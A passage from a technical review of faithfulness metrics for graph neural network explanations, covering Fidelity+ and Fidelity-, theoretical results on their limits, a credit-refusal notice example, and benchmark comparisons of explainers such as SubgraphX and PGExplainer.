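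Yao and Zhao compute the same two yes-or-no results for each prediction and call them Necessity Fidelity and Sufficiency Fidelity, but "without claiming causal probabilities". They also decline to multiply the averages to get a joint probability of necessity and sufficiency. Multiplying would be valid only if passing one test were independent of passing the other, and nobody has shown that.

On one synthetic data set, Tan and colleagues' own explainer had a PN of 77% and a PS of 68%. The share of explanations that passed both tests could therefore be anything from 45% to 68%. The product of the two scores is 52%, and the published $F_{NS}$ is 72%, more than the largest possible share. An evaluator who wants to know how many explanations pass both tests can count them.

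Yao and Zhao are right about the label, and Cai and colleagues are right that masking is a genuine intervention. Each score measures the exact effect of one specified change to the model's input. Turning that effect into a probability of necessity or sufficiency requires a distribution over the ways the explanation could be absent, which the scores don't provide.

The effect is also on the model, which may have learned something other than the process that generated the data. Yao and Zhao reserve causal language for artificial data that they generated by a process they wrote themselves. On that data, they record separately whether RACE finds the type of edge the model uses and whether it finds the type that produced the labels. In one variant, the labels depended on a combination of edge types that the GNN failed to learn, and its accuracy stayed at about 25%, which is chance for four classes.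 RACE also fell to chance at finding the edges that produced the labels, as expected of any method that learns about the data only by querying the model.

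## What has been proved about the scores

Most proofs about Fidelity+ and Fidelity- cover a family of removal tests. The results are largely negative, though several assume conditions that few trained networks meet exactly.

### One form for many scores

Both scores make a single change to the input and measure the effect on one output probability. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, noticed that the other faithfulness scores for graph networks differ from these two only in which changes they allow and how they measure the effect. Let *G* be the original graph, *G′* an altered version of it, and *d* a measure of the distance between the model's outputs for the two. Then

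$$\text{Suf}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim P_S}\left[d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)\right]$$

$$\text{Nec}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim P_{\bar{S}}}\left[d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The distribution $P_S$ produces altered graphs that leave the explanation set intact, and $P_{\bar{S}}$ produces altered graphs that leave the complement intact. A good explanation has a small Suf, because changes elsewhere hardly affect the output, and a large Nec.

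For Fidelity-, $P_S$ puts all its weight on the graph with everything outside *S* deleted, and *d* is the change in the probability of the predicted class. For Fidelity+, $P_{\bar{S}}$ puts all its weight on the graph with everything in *S* deleted. The nitro group's Fidelity- of 0.10 is therefore its Suf, and its Fidelity+ of 0.55 is its Nec.

Azzolin and colleagues take the absolute value of the change, which the original formulas do not. A Fidelity- of −0.07 is better than zero under the original formula, but it becomes a Suf of 0.07, which is as bad as a fall of the same size.

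| Score | Measure of the effect | Allowed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity- | Change in the predicted class's probability | Delete everything outside *S* |
| Robust Fidelity- | The same | Delete random edges outside *S* |
| Unfaithfulness | Divergence between the full sets of class probabilities | Set all features outside *S* to zero |
| Fidelity+ | Change in the predicted class's probability | Delete everything in *S* |
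| Robust Fidelity+ | The same | Delete random edges in *S* |

The form does not specify what deleting an edge does inside the network. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) examines this question.

### Disagreement as large as the scale allows

Azzolin and colleagues prove that two scores of this form can differ by the full range of *d* for the same explanation. Suppose an explanation has a perfect Suf of 0 under one distribution, and some altered graph that this distribution never produces still contains the explanation but changes the model's output as much as possible. A second distribution that puts all its weight on that graph gives the explanation the worst possible Suf. The argument for Nec starts with an explanation whose alteration always changes the output a great deal under one distribution, and needs one altered graph that keeps the complement and leaves the output unchanged.

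Such graphs are easy to find. The four-node example from *Zorro* contains one, the graph with an unmarked node at −2. Published scores also tend to be computed on graphs altered in different ways: one after blanking features, another after deleting every edge outside the explanation, and a third after deleting only some of those edges.

The proof shows that the form of the scores does not limit how much they can disagree, but it uses a second distribution hand-picked for one model and one explanation. It does not show how much two published scores disagree on a trained network. Azzolin and colleagues examined that question with Motif2, a collection of 24,000 artificial graphs. Each graph joins a base (a ladder, a tree or a wheel) to a motif, and the motif determines the class. Further graphs attach the same motifs to bases absent from training.

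They trained three networks, LECI, GSAT and CIGA, each of which selects an explanation while making its prediction. They computed sufficiency under two sets of allowed changes. In the first, they swapped everything outside the explanation for the corresponding part of another graph and deleted random edges, while in the second they only deleted random edges. The figures below are averages over five random seeds, rescaled so that 100 is perfect.

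| Bases | Allowed changes | LECI | GSAT | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Swap and delete | 81 ± 3 | 78 ± 1 | 65 ± 7 |
| As in training | Delete only | 82 ± 3 | 84 ± 2 | 73 ± 6 |
| New | Swap and delete | 83 ± 6 | 76 ± 2 | 85 ± 9 |
| New | Delete only | 88 ± 6 | 79 ± 3 | 86 ± 3 |

On the familiar bases, LECI beats GSAT under one set of changes and loses to it under the other. On the new bases, CIGA and LECI swap ranks. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that the metrics are not interchangeable, but these reversals are weak evidence for that because the gaps are two or three points, about the size of the variation between seeds or smaller. On two further data sets, the ranking was the same under both sets of changes. CIGA's move from last place to first is much larger, but that comparison varies the graphs to be explained as well as the allowed changes.

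The absolute scores are more informative than the rankings. In all 18 pairs of figures across the three data sets, the explanation scored higher when the evaluator only deleted edges, by as much as 15 points. An evaluator can therefore inflate a score by choosing gentler changes. Azzolin and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret a faithfulness score without knowing its settings, and that a company certifying its own explanations, such as a bank, should have to disclose them.

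The measure *d* matters less, provided it compares all the class probabilities. Every such measure is zero only when the outputs are identical, so the choice among them doesn't change which explanations count as perfect. Fidelity- uses only one class and can miss a change in the others. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and with the explanation alone it gives 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39. Fidelity- is 0, even though the probabilities of the second and third classes have swapped.

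### Padding an explanation with irrelevant edges

Fidelity+ has a blind spot that doesn't depend on a hand-picked distribution. Suppose a GNN with one message-passing layer classifies nodes, and its input is a chain of eleven nodes, $u_1$ to $u_{11}$, in which each node sends messages only to the one before it. We want to explain the predicted class of $u_1$. With one layer, a message travels one step, so only the edge from $u_2$ can affect $u_1$. Suppose the model gives the predicted class a probability of 0.90 with that edge and 0.40 without it.

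One explainer marks the edge from $u_2$, and another marks all ten edges in the chain. Removing either explanation leaves $u_1$ with no incoming message, so the probability falls to 0.40 and Fidelity+ is 0.50 for both. Azzolin and colleagues use the chain to illustrate this problem with necessity scores, but Fidelity- also fails to distinguish the two explanations. Keeping either one preserves the message from $u_2$, so Fidelity- is 0 for both. Of the usual metrics, only sparsity differs, at 0.9 for the single edge and 0 for the whole chain.

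Azzolin and colleagues prove that Fidelity+ does not depend on how many truly irrelevant edges an explanation contains, meaning edges whose removal has no effect on the output. Robust Fidelity+ has the same defect, because it decides separately for each edge whether to delete it. If an explanation has *r* relevant edges and each edge survives with probability *q*, the chance of losing at least one relevant edge is $1 - q^r$, however many irrelevant edges there are.

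Their repair is to delete a fixed number of edges, *b*, chosen at random from the explanation. The chance of hitting at least one relevant edge is then

$$1 - \binom{|S| - r}{b} \Big/ \binom{|S|}{b}$$

which falls as the explanation grows. In the chain with *b* = 1, the evaluator is certain to delete the relevant edge if the explanation contains nothing else, and has a one in ten chance if it contains all ten edges.

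| Explanation | Sparsity | Fidelity- | Fidelity+ | Repaired score, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edge from $u_2$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All ten edges | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Setting *b* as a share of the explanation brings the defect back, because longer explanations lose more edges. Setting it as a share of the input graph makes the score depend on parts of the graph outside the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set *b* as a share of the average graph size in the data set. In their example of the problem, a two-edge explanation has one relevant edge and the budget is 10% of the input graph. If the graph has 10 edges, the evaluator deletes one edge of the explanation, which is the relevant one half the time. If the graph has 20 edges, the evaluator deletes both, so it always removes the relevant one. Explanations with fewer than *b* edges still need a separate rule.

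Azzolin and colleagues tested the repair on GSAT's explanations for Motif2, marking either the top 30% or the top 90% of edges. With the larger explanation, robust Fidelity+ rose from 18 to 21, slightly favouring it, while the repaired score fell from 54 to 34. The settings help explain the size of that fall. For the repaired score, they set *b* to 30% of the average graph, so in a graph of average size they deleted all of the smaller explanation and a third of the larger one. For robust Fidelity+, they deleted each marked edge with a probability of 0.3, which removes about 9% of the graph for the smaller explanation and 27% for the larger one. Tripling the number of deleted edges barely changed the output, as one would expect if most of the added edges mattered little to GSAT.

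This defect matters mainly when explanations differ in size, as they do under a threshold, or when an evaluator uses Fidelity+ to decide how large an explanation should be. It is less serious when explainers are compared at equal sparsity, because an explanation with more irrelevant edges then necessarily has fewer relevant ones, and Fidelity+ can reflect that shortage.

The repaired score also measures something different from Fidelity+. The set {A, B} has the same Fidelity+ in the OR and AND models, but its repaired score with *b* = 1 is 1 in the AND model and 0 in the OR model. The repaired score therefore distinguishes the two models, but it gives no credit for redundant evidence.

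### When only the whole graph is perfect

Another theorem from Azzolin and colleagues concerns injective GNNs, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Researchers value injectivity because a network cannot distinguish two graphs if it maps them to the same output. Injectivity is also a condition for a GNN to match the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a standard procedure for distinguishing graphs.

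An explanation is strictly faithful if it is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary, where "strictly" means that any shift in the output counts as a change. For an injective GNN that classifies whole graphs, the only strictly faithful explanation is the entire graph. For an injective GNN that classifies nodes and has *L* layers, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within *L* steps of the node being classified.

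The proof relies on the network being injective, which means that changing any part of the graph whose messages reach the output changes the output. If an explanation omits such a part, an evaluator can change the output by altering it, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. A strictly sufficient explanation must therefore include everything that can reach the output. Changes outside that explanation cannot affect the output, and any change inside it does.

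Such an explanation carries no information about what the network has learned, because anyone can write it down before training from the graph and the number of layers. If one injective GNN predicts whether nitrotoluene is mutagenic and another predicts whether it dissolves in water, the perfect explanation is the same ten edges for both.

The theorem assumes that there are two classes, that a node classifier gathers messages only from neighbours, and that the evaluator may delete or alter parts of the graph but not add any. If additions are allowed, there may be no strictly faithful explanation, because an evaluator can always attach the pattern that identifies the other class. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator measures changes in probability. In the accuracy version of the scores, a shift from 0.90 to 0.89 counts as no change, and a smaller explanation can be perfect.

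Real networks may not satisfy the main assumption either. Azzolin and colleagues mention recent doubts about whether training can produce a truly injective classifier. They also accept settling for an explanation that is faithful enough and smaller than the whole graph. The theorem is a reason not to aim for a Fidelity- of exactly zero, but it does not count against preferring an explanation that scores 0.05 to one of the same size that scores 0.40.

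It also limits the result about padding. In an injective GNN that classifies whole graphs, every edge affects the output a little, so no edge is irrelevant and the proof about Fidelity+ does not apply. Most trained networks probably fall between the two kinds that the theorems describe, with many edges that have a small effect.

### Networks in two modules

The theorem need not apply to self-explainable GNNs, such as the three tested on Motif2, because they have two modules. A detector selects part of the graph as the explanation, and a classifier makes the prediction from it. If the detector selects the same part however the rest of the graph changes, and the classifier uses only that part, those changes cannot affect the output. If the classifier is also injective, every change to the explanation does affect the output. The explanation is then strictly faithful, may be small, and depends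 on what the detector has learned.

Actual designs leak. Azzolin and colleagues list four conditions for keeping the complement out of the prediction:

- The detector must give unselected edges a score of exactly zero, where many designs give them a small positive weight.
- The classifier must start from the raw node features, because the detector's internal states already mix in information from the whole graph.
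- The final pooling must cover only the selected part.
- The classifier must not use shortcuts that pass messages between distant nodes.

Popular designs don't fully meet these conditions, and adding what they lack gave mixed results. Adding exact zeros raised the faithfulness of a network called RAGE from 33 to 46 on a set of molecules. The same change disrupted GSAT's training on Motif2, lowering its accuracy from 92% to 53% and its faithfulness from 61 to 24. Exact zeros are hard to combine with gradient-based training. A network that met all four conditions would still need a stable detector, because changing the complement can make an unstable one select something else.

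Earlier measurements had cast doubt on faithfulness by design. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the explanations of four self-explainable networks with random subgraphs of the same size. On BBBP, the permeability data, the network GISST had a Fidelity- of 0.29 and a Fidelity+ of 0.16, while random subgraphs scored 0.21 and 0.20, which is better on both measures. Another network, PIGNN+P, clearly beat random subgraphs on the same molecules, with a Fidelity- of 0.07 against 0.20. On an artificial data set it did far worse than random, with a Fidelity+ of 0.01 against 0.50. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic failure, in which the modules' explanations have nothing to do with how the network infers the label.

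Sufficiency also matters because designers use some of these networks to get predictions that hold up on unfamiliar graphs. Even if the detector finds exactly the motif that determines the class, some change to the base can still alter the output unless that explanation is strictly sufficient. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues conclude that finding the right motif is not enough. Across nine combinations of network and data set, their score combining the explanation's faithfulness and its overlap with the true motif had a correlation of −0.83 with the gap in fit between familiar and unfamiliar graphs.

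### Small explanations with zero faithfulness

Designers usually train the detector by rewarding correct predictions and penalising large explanations. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) showed that, in the ideal case, this training produces what they call a minimal explanation, the smallest part of the graph from which the model still predicts the original class. The ideal case assumes perfect accuracy and a detector that makes clean yes-or-no selections.

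A minimal explanation can have zero faithfulness. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a graph has at least one edge, like the earlier OR model but with edges in place of A and B. If the graph is a triangle, any single edge is a minimal explanation. It is perfectly sufficient, because the output stays at 1 whatever happens to the other two edges. But removing it also leaves the output at 1, so its necessity is 0, and so is its faithfulness, which is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. For this classifier, an explanation has nonzero necessity only if it contains every edge in the graph.

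A prime implicant explanation, based on an idea from logic, is a part of the graph that guarantees the predicted class whatever else of the original graph is present. Removing anything from it loses the guarantee. In general, an explanation has perfect sufficiency exactly when it contains at least one prime implicant. It has non-zero necessity exactly when it overlaps with every prime implicant, provided the evaluator gives every possible deletion within the explanation some chance of occurring.

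Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that a minimal explanation is always a prime implicant, and therefore sufficient, if the class depends only on whether the graph contains some pattern, as it does in many benchmarks for graph explainers. The guarantee fails for a rule such as "every node has an edge". In the triangle, one edge and its two end points satisfy this rule, so they form a minimal explanation. But adding the third node without its edges breaks the rule, so the explanation is not sufficient.

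Fidelity- for that single edge depends on how the evaluator removes the rest of the graph. Keeping only the edge and its end points gives a Fidelity- of 0. Setting the other two edges to zero leaves the third node in the graph with no edges, which gives a Fidelity- of 1. On any graph where "there is an edge" and "every node has an edge" give the same answer, the two rules also have the same minimal explanations, so someone who saw only those explanations could not tell which rule the model follows.

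Zero faithfulness means that the single edge is a bad explanation only if one insists on a combined score. As with {A} in the OR model, the two separate scores of 0 correctly show that the edge is sufficient but not necessary. Combining them with a harmonic mean makes the edge look like a complete failure, and the characterization score of Amara and colleagues would do the same.

### Three criteria and three winners

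The proofs so far concern graphs. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take inputs of any kind and compare DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are Fidelity+ and Fidelity-, with a third criterion called infidelity. Infidelity treats the importance scores as predictions of how far the output will fall under a change to the input:

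$$\text{Infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\big(\phi^\top I - [p(x) - p(x - I)]\big)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of importance scores and *I* is a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the input *x*. The term $\phi^\top I$ is the predicted fall in the model's output, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. Low infidelity is good because it means the predicted fall is close to the actual one.

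Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of the three criteria can reverse the ranking given by another. Their counterexample is a model with four features, A to D, each present or absent. All four are present in the input to be explained. The model's outputs, rescaled here to between 0 and 1, are as follows.

| Features present | Output | Features present | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | A, B | 0.05 |
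| B, C, D | 0.40 | C, D | 0.30 |
| A, C, D | 0.85 | B, C | 0.35 |
| A, B, D | 0.90 | A, D | 0.25 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 | | |

Three explainers assign different importance scores. For infidelity, the evaluator removes one feature at a time and averages the squared errors. For the other two criteria, the evaluator uses the two highest-scoring features as the explanation set.

| Importance of A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Fidelity- (low is good) | Fidelity+ (high is good) |
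|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | A, B | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | B, C | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | C, D | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

A different explanation ranks first on each criterion. The one that ranks first on infidelity ranks last on the other two. Its importance score for each feature equals the drop in the model's output when that feature alone is removed, so it makes no errors in the infidelity test. But these scores do not reliably predict the effect of removing two features together. Removing C alone lowers the output by 0.10 and removing D alone lowers it by 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.95.

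Interaction also allows Fidelity+ and Fidelity- to rank {B, C} and {C, D} differently. Without it, the two scores would add up to the same total for every explanation. Here the totals are 1.40 for {B, C} and 1.65 for {C, D}, and {C, D} has both the higher Fidelity+ and the higher Fidelity-.

The outputs in this example never fall when a feature is added, so the reversals do not depend on an erratic model. But Shanklin and colleagues chose the numbers to produce the reversals, and the proof does not show how often trained models behave this way.

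### Choosing a test to suit the use

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues suggest choosing a score by how strict it is. Where the stakes are high or someone may tamper with inputs, the evaluator should allow every conceivable change and count any shift in the output. For low-stakes uses, deletions alone may be enough. An explanation that is strictly sufficient under all changes is also strictly sufficient under deletions alone, so the strict test is the safe choice. This advice helps an evaluator choose which changes to allow, but it doesn't resolve the conflict in the four-feature model, because no criterion there is a stricter version of another.

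Shanklin and colleagues attribute that conflict to ambiguity in the explanation itself. A list of marked features may mean that the prediction depended on those features or that they were enough to produce it, and a list of importance scores may be a forecast of what removing each feature would do. The three criteria test these different claims, so more careful measurement will not reconcile them. On this view, the evaluator has to decide which claim the explanation makes and justify that choice by how people use it.

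Their test case is the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses credit. The law requires the notice to give the "principal reasons", and official guidance requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons for machine-learning models. Their procedure compares the applicant with the profile of an approved applicant and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the factors could change from the approved profile to the applicant's. The notice names the factors with the largest shares of the difference.

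The approved profile serves as the replacement value, and the purpose of the notice helps determine which profile to choose. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold. One example in the official guidance likewise compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a profile, although its published illustration uses a distinctly favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

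Knowing how an explanation will be used does not settle how it should treat interactions between features. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. The Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

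Fidelity+ and Fidelity- disagree about this applicant as well. The scores below use log-odds, with the approved profile as the replacement value.

| Reasons in the notice | Fidelity+ (high is good) | Fidelity- (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | **4** |
| Credit use, missed payments | **7** | 6.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 5.5 |

The notice chosen by the Shapley method also does best on Fidelity-, because missed payments and inquiries account for the most risk on their own. A notice that names credit use and missed payments does best on Fidelity+, because correcting those two would lower the risk most. Naming credit history instead of credit use would do equally well. Fidelity+ should arguably be used to choose a notice meant to help people improve or correct their applications, while Fidelity- should be used for one meant to record which factors could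 have justified the refusal by themselves.

American law gives these notices more than one purpose, including educating applicants and discouraging discrimination, and prescribes no single method for selecting the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend ranking factors by their individual effects. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so such a ranking would give neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions, so in their example the intended use justifies the choice of replacement value but not the choice between the two scores.

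## Comparisons of explainers at equal sparsity

An explainer can usually improve both scores by marking more of the input. In their survey, Yuan and colleagues compared seven explainers with a control that gives every edge a random importance score. On Graph-Twitter, their dataset of tweet graphs, the control had a Fidelity+ of 0.13 and a Fidelity- of 0.28 when it marked 30% of the edges. Keeping a random 30% of the edges is the same as removing a random 70%, so if the evaluator removes edges the same way in both tests, marking 70% would raise the control's Fidelity+ from 0.13 to 0.28.

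SubgraphX, the best of the seven explainers, also had a Fidelity+ of 0.28, but it marked only 30% of the edges, while the random control marked 70%. A table that left out explanation size would show the two as tied. On Graph-SST5, a dataset of sentences labeled with five grades of sentiment, the random control would beat every explainer, with 0.30 against 0.24 for SubgraphX. Its Fidelity- would also be fairly good. On Graph-Twitter it would score 0.13, better than two of the seven explainers.

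### What to hold equal

Yuan and colleagues suggest that every explainer mark the same percentage of the input. This is easy to do, but it overrides each explainer's estimate of how much of the input matters. In BA-2Motifs (also called BA2), a collection of house and cycle graphs, each graph has about 25 edges, and five or six of them form the motif. An explainer required to mark 30% of the edges marks seven or eight, so even a perfect one must include some irrelevant edges.

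Fixing the number of edges instead makes sparsity vary from graph to graph. An average over all the graphs then combines an easier test on small graphs with a harder one on large graphs.

Plotting each score against sparsity avoids choosing one size. Suppose two explainers have the following Fidelity+ (the numbers are invented):

| Share of edges marked | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
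| 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A and B are tied at 30% and on the average over the three sizes, which is roughly what the area under the curve measures. Only the full curve shows that A finds the decisive edges at once while B needs half the graph, which makes A much better for anyone who wants a short explanation. But when curves cross, there is no overall winner, and an author can draw attention to the range that favours a new method. Each point is also an average over many graphs, so a curve doesn't show whether an explainer does moderately well on all of them or very well on half.

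### Edges, nodes and weights

Holding sparsity equal is harder when explainers return different kinds of explanation. SubgraphX, for example, returns a connected piece of the graph (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021, *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*). It starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time, and if the graph splits, it keeps only the largest piece. A tree search tries many orders of removal and returns the best small piece it finds.

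The size of such an explanation changes in jumps. In nitrotoluene, removing the nitrogen atom cuts off both oxygens, so the molecule goes from ten atoms to seven. The SubgraphX paper sets the same maximum number of nodes for every method and compares them at "similar" levels of sparsity, because sparsity can't be controlled exactly.

Two of the other explainers in that paper, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, score edges instead of nodes. To compare them with SubgraphX, the paper marks the end points of the important edges. The three nitro edges then become four atoms, and a sparsity of 0.7 in edges becomes 0.6 in atoms. Three bonds scattered around the molecule can touch six atoms, which lowers the sparsity to 0.4. Scattered edges therefore produce a larger explanation than the same number of clustered edges. If the evaluator limits the number of nodes instead, an explainer that scatters its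 edges has to drop some of them.

Explanations with weights between 0 and 1 are even harder to match in size. In a graph with ten edges, giving every edge a weight of 0.3 produces the same total weight as keeping three edges at full strength, but the first explanation changes every message and the second deletes seven edges. Thresholding the weights to 0 or 1 gives each explanation a definite size, but the test then uses a different mask from the one the explainer optimised.

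Even at equal sparsity, "removal" can mean different things. The SubgraphX paper sets the features of removed nodes to zero but keeps their edges, on the ground that graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure. A zeroed node sends nothing informative in the first layer, but it still receives messages from its neighbours and passes them along from the second layer on, so it continues to connect the parts of the graph on either side of it. This matters most in BA-2Motifs, where every node starts with the same features and only the structure distinguishes the classes.

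Explanation size can change Fidelity+ as much as the choice of method does. On BBBP, the permeability data, SubgraphX had a Fidelity+ of 0.45 in the survey, at a sparsity of 0.7. One experiment in the SubgraphX paper reports 0.66 on 50 molecules from the same collection, where an explanation could include up to 14 of about 25 atoms. The models and samples may also differ, so size may not explain the whole gap, but both scores are for the same method and the higher one does not reflect an improvement to it.

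### An early benchmark

The scores below come from a later revision of the 2020 survey by Yuan and colleagues. They use the probability versions of both metrics, at a sparsity of 0.7. Each cell gives Fidelity+ (higher is better), then Fidelity- (lower is better).

| Explainer | Graph-Twitter | Graph-SST2 | Graph-SST5 | BBBP | BA-2Motifs | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 / 0.28 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.30 | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.19 / 0.26 |
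| SubgraphX | 0.28 / −0.11 | 0.32 / −0.03 | 0.24 / −0.03 | 0.45 / −0.02 | 0.86 / 0.07 | 0.32 / −0.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 / −0.02 | 0.24 / −0.01 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.25 | n/a |
| GNN-GI | 0.26 / −0.07 | 0.26 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.52 | 0.17 / 0.13 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.25 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.29 / 0.00 |
| PGExplainer | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.19 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.07 |
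| GNN-LRP | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.34 / 0.00 |
| DeepLift | 0.23 / −0.04 | 0.25 / −0.02 | 0.19 / 0.07 | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.42 | 0.04 / 0.28 |

The first three data sets contain text, BBBP contains molecules, and the last two are artificial. The model classifies whole graphs in every data set except BA-Shapes, where it classifies nodes. Grad-CAM can't explain node classifications. Grad-CAM and DeepLift come from work on images. GNN-LRP traces the prediction back along paths through the graph, and GNN-GI is a simpler version of it. GNNExplainer learns a separate mask for each input, whereas PGExplainer trains a second network on the whole data set to predict which edges matter.

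SubgraphX had the best Fidelity+ on five of the six data sets and the best Fidelity- on five. Yuan and colleagues recommended it as a comparison for all future studies. They recommended GNNExplainer and PGExplainer only for node classification, and GNN-GI and GNN-LRP only for real-world data.

They also used the random control to check the scores themselves. They took the fact that most explainers scored better than random marking as a sign that the scores are correct. When an explainer scored worse, they attributed this to a flaw in the explainer, such as DeepLift ignoring the structure of the graph. Both interpretations may be right, but together they mean that no result could have counted against the scores.

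The random control is more useful for judging how much an explainer adds. On Graph-SST5, removing the edges that GNNExplainer marked lowered the probability by 0.144, and removing random edges lowered it by 0.142. GNNExplainer beats random marking here, as the survey reports for all its text data, but a gap of 0.002 is no practical advantage. Its lead is clearer on Fidelity-, where it scores 0.25 and the control scores 0.30.

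The motifs planted in BA-Shapes indicate which edges should matter, so explainers can be checked there without masking. Yuan and colleagues measured how well five of the explainers ranked those edges above the others. GNN-LRP came first, followed by GNNExplainer, GNN-GI, PGExplainer and DeepLift. Fidelity+ and Fidelity- each give the same order, except that PGExplainer and GNN-GI swap places. This agreement supports the scores, but it comes from one data set, and as Yuan and colleagues note, a trained model may not rely on the planted motif.

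### BA-2Motifs and the meaning of one half

On BA-2Motifs, random marking had a Fidelity+ of 0.49, far above its score on any other data set, partly because the motifs are easy to damage. If an evaluator removes each edge with a probability of 0.3, the chance of breaking a five-edge cycle is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. For the six-edge house, it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%.

The value itself, close to one half, has a simple interpretation. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the model is almost certain of its original predictions. Suppose also that the removal destroys everything that distinguishes a house from a cycle, so that the model returns the same average probability of "house", *q*, for damaged graphs of either class. Graphs with a house lose 1 − *q*, and graphs with a cycle lose *q*. The average loss is

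$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) + \tfrac{1}{2}q = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever *q* is. It makes no difference whether the model defaults to one class or becomes undecided. On this data set, a score of about 0.5 is therefore what an evaluator should expect from any removal that wipes out the evidence, however crude. The control's Fidelity- of 0.54 fits this reading. Removing a random 70% of the edges does hardly more harm than removing 30%, because there is little left to lose.

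For Fidelity+ to be well above one half, removing the explanation must push the model towards the wrong class, not just take away evidence for the right one. SubgraphX scored 0.86. If neither class can lose more than 1 on average, each must have lost at least 2 × 0.86 − 1, or about 0.7. Graphs that contained a cycle must therefore have mostly been classified as houses, as they were when Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues removed INSIDE-GNN's top five edges. The high score accurately reflects the model's behaviour, but part of it comes from the model's reaction to broken graphs, which is weak evidence of how it recognises intact ones.

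On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer has the best Fidelity- of any explainer (0.02, ahead of SubgraphX at 0.07), but its Fidelity+ of 0.11 is far worse than random. The edges it marked were almost entirely sufficient for the prediction, but the remaining edges were mostly sufficient too. Whether a reader would choose PGExplainer or reject it therefore depends on which of the two metrics they use.

Redundancy probably explains this, as in the OR model. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, and the network may recognise each motif from several partial cues, some inside the marked edges and some outside. The default class can't explain the result, because a model that had fallen back on one class would have lost about 0.5 on one test or the other. PGExplainer also can't have simply marked the whole motif in every graph, because removing the whole motif should erase the difference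 between the classes and cause a drop of about 0.5, unless the pattern of deleted edges itself reveals the class.

The sum of the two scores supports the same conclusion. It equals a constant for the data set plus the interaction between the marked edges and the rest. The sum is 1.03 for random marking, 0.93 for SubgraphX and 0.14 for PGExplainer. If the evaluator removed edges the same way throughout, these differences come entirely from the interaction, which means that PGExplainer's marked edges and the remaining edges duplicate each other unusually closely. The characterization score does not measure this overlap separately. With equal weights, it is 0.90 for SubgraphX, 0.47 for random marking and 0.20 for PGExplainer, so PGExplainer ranks below random marking even though it found nearly sufficient evidence.

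### Why SubgraphX does so well

SubgraphX had a negative Fidelity- on five of the six data sets, so on average its explanations exaggerated the predictions instead of reproducing them. Azzolin and colleagues take absolute values, which makes zero the ideal. If zero is the ideal, SubgraphX drops from first to fifth on Graph-Twitter, behind Grad-CAM, DeepLift, GNN-GI and PGExplainer. This ranking is rough because it ignores the minus signs of the averages, whereas a proper correction would take absolute values for each graph before averaging.

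The way SubgraphX chooses its explanations helps to account for the scores. It ranks candidate pieces by their Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding the piece *S* to different collections *T* of the other nodes:

$$p(T \cup S) - p(T)$$

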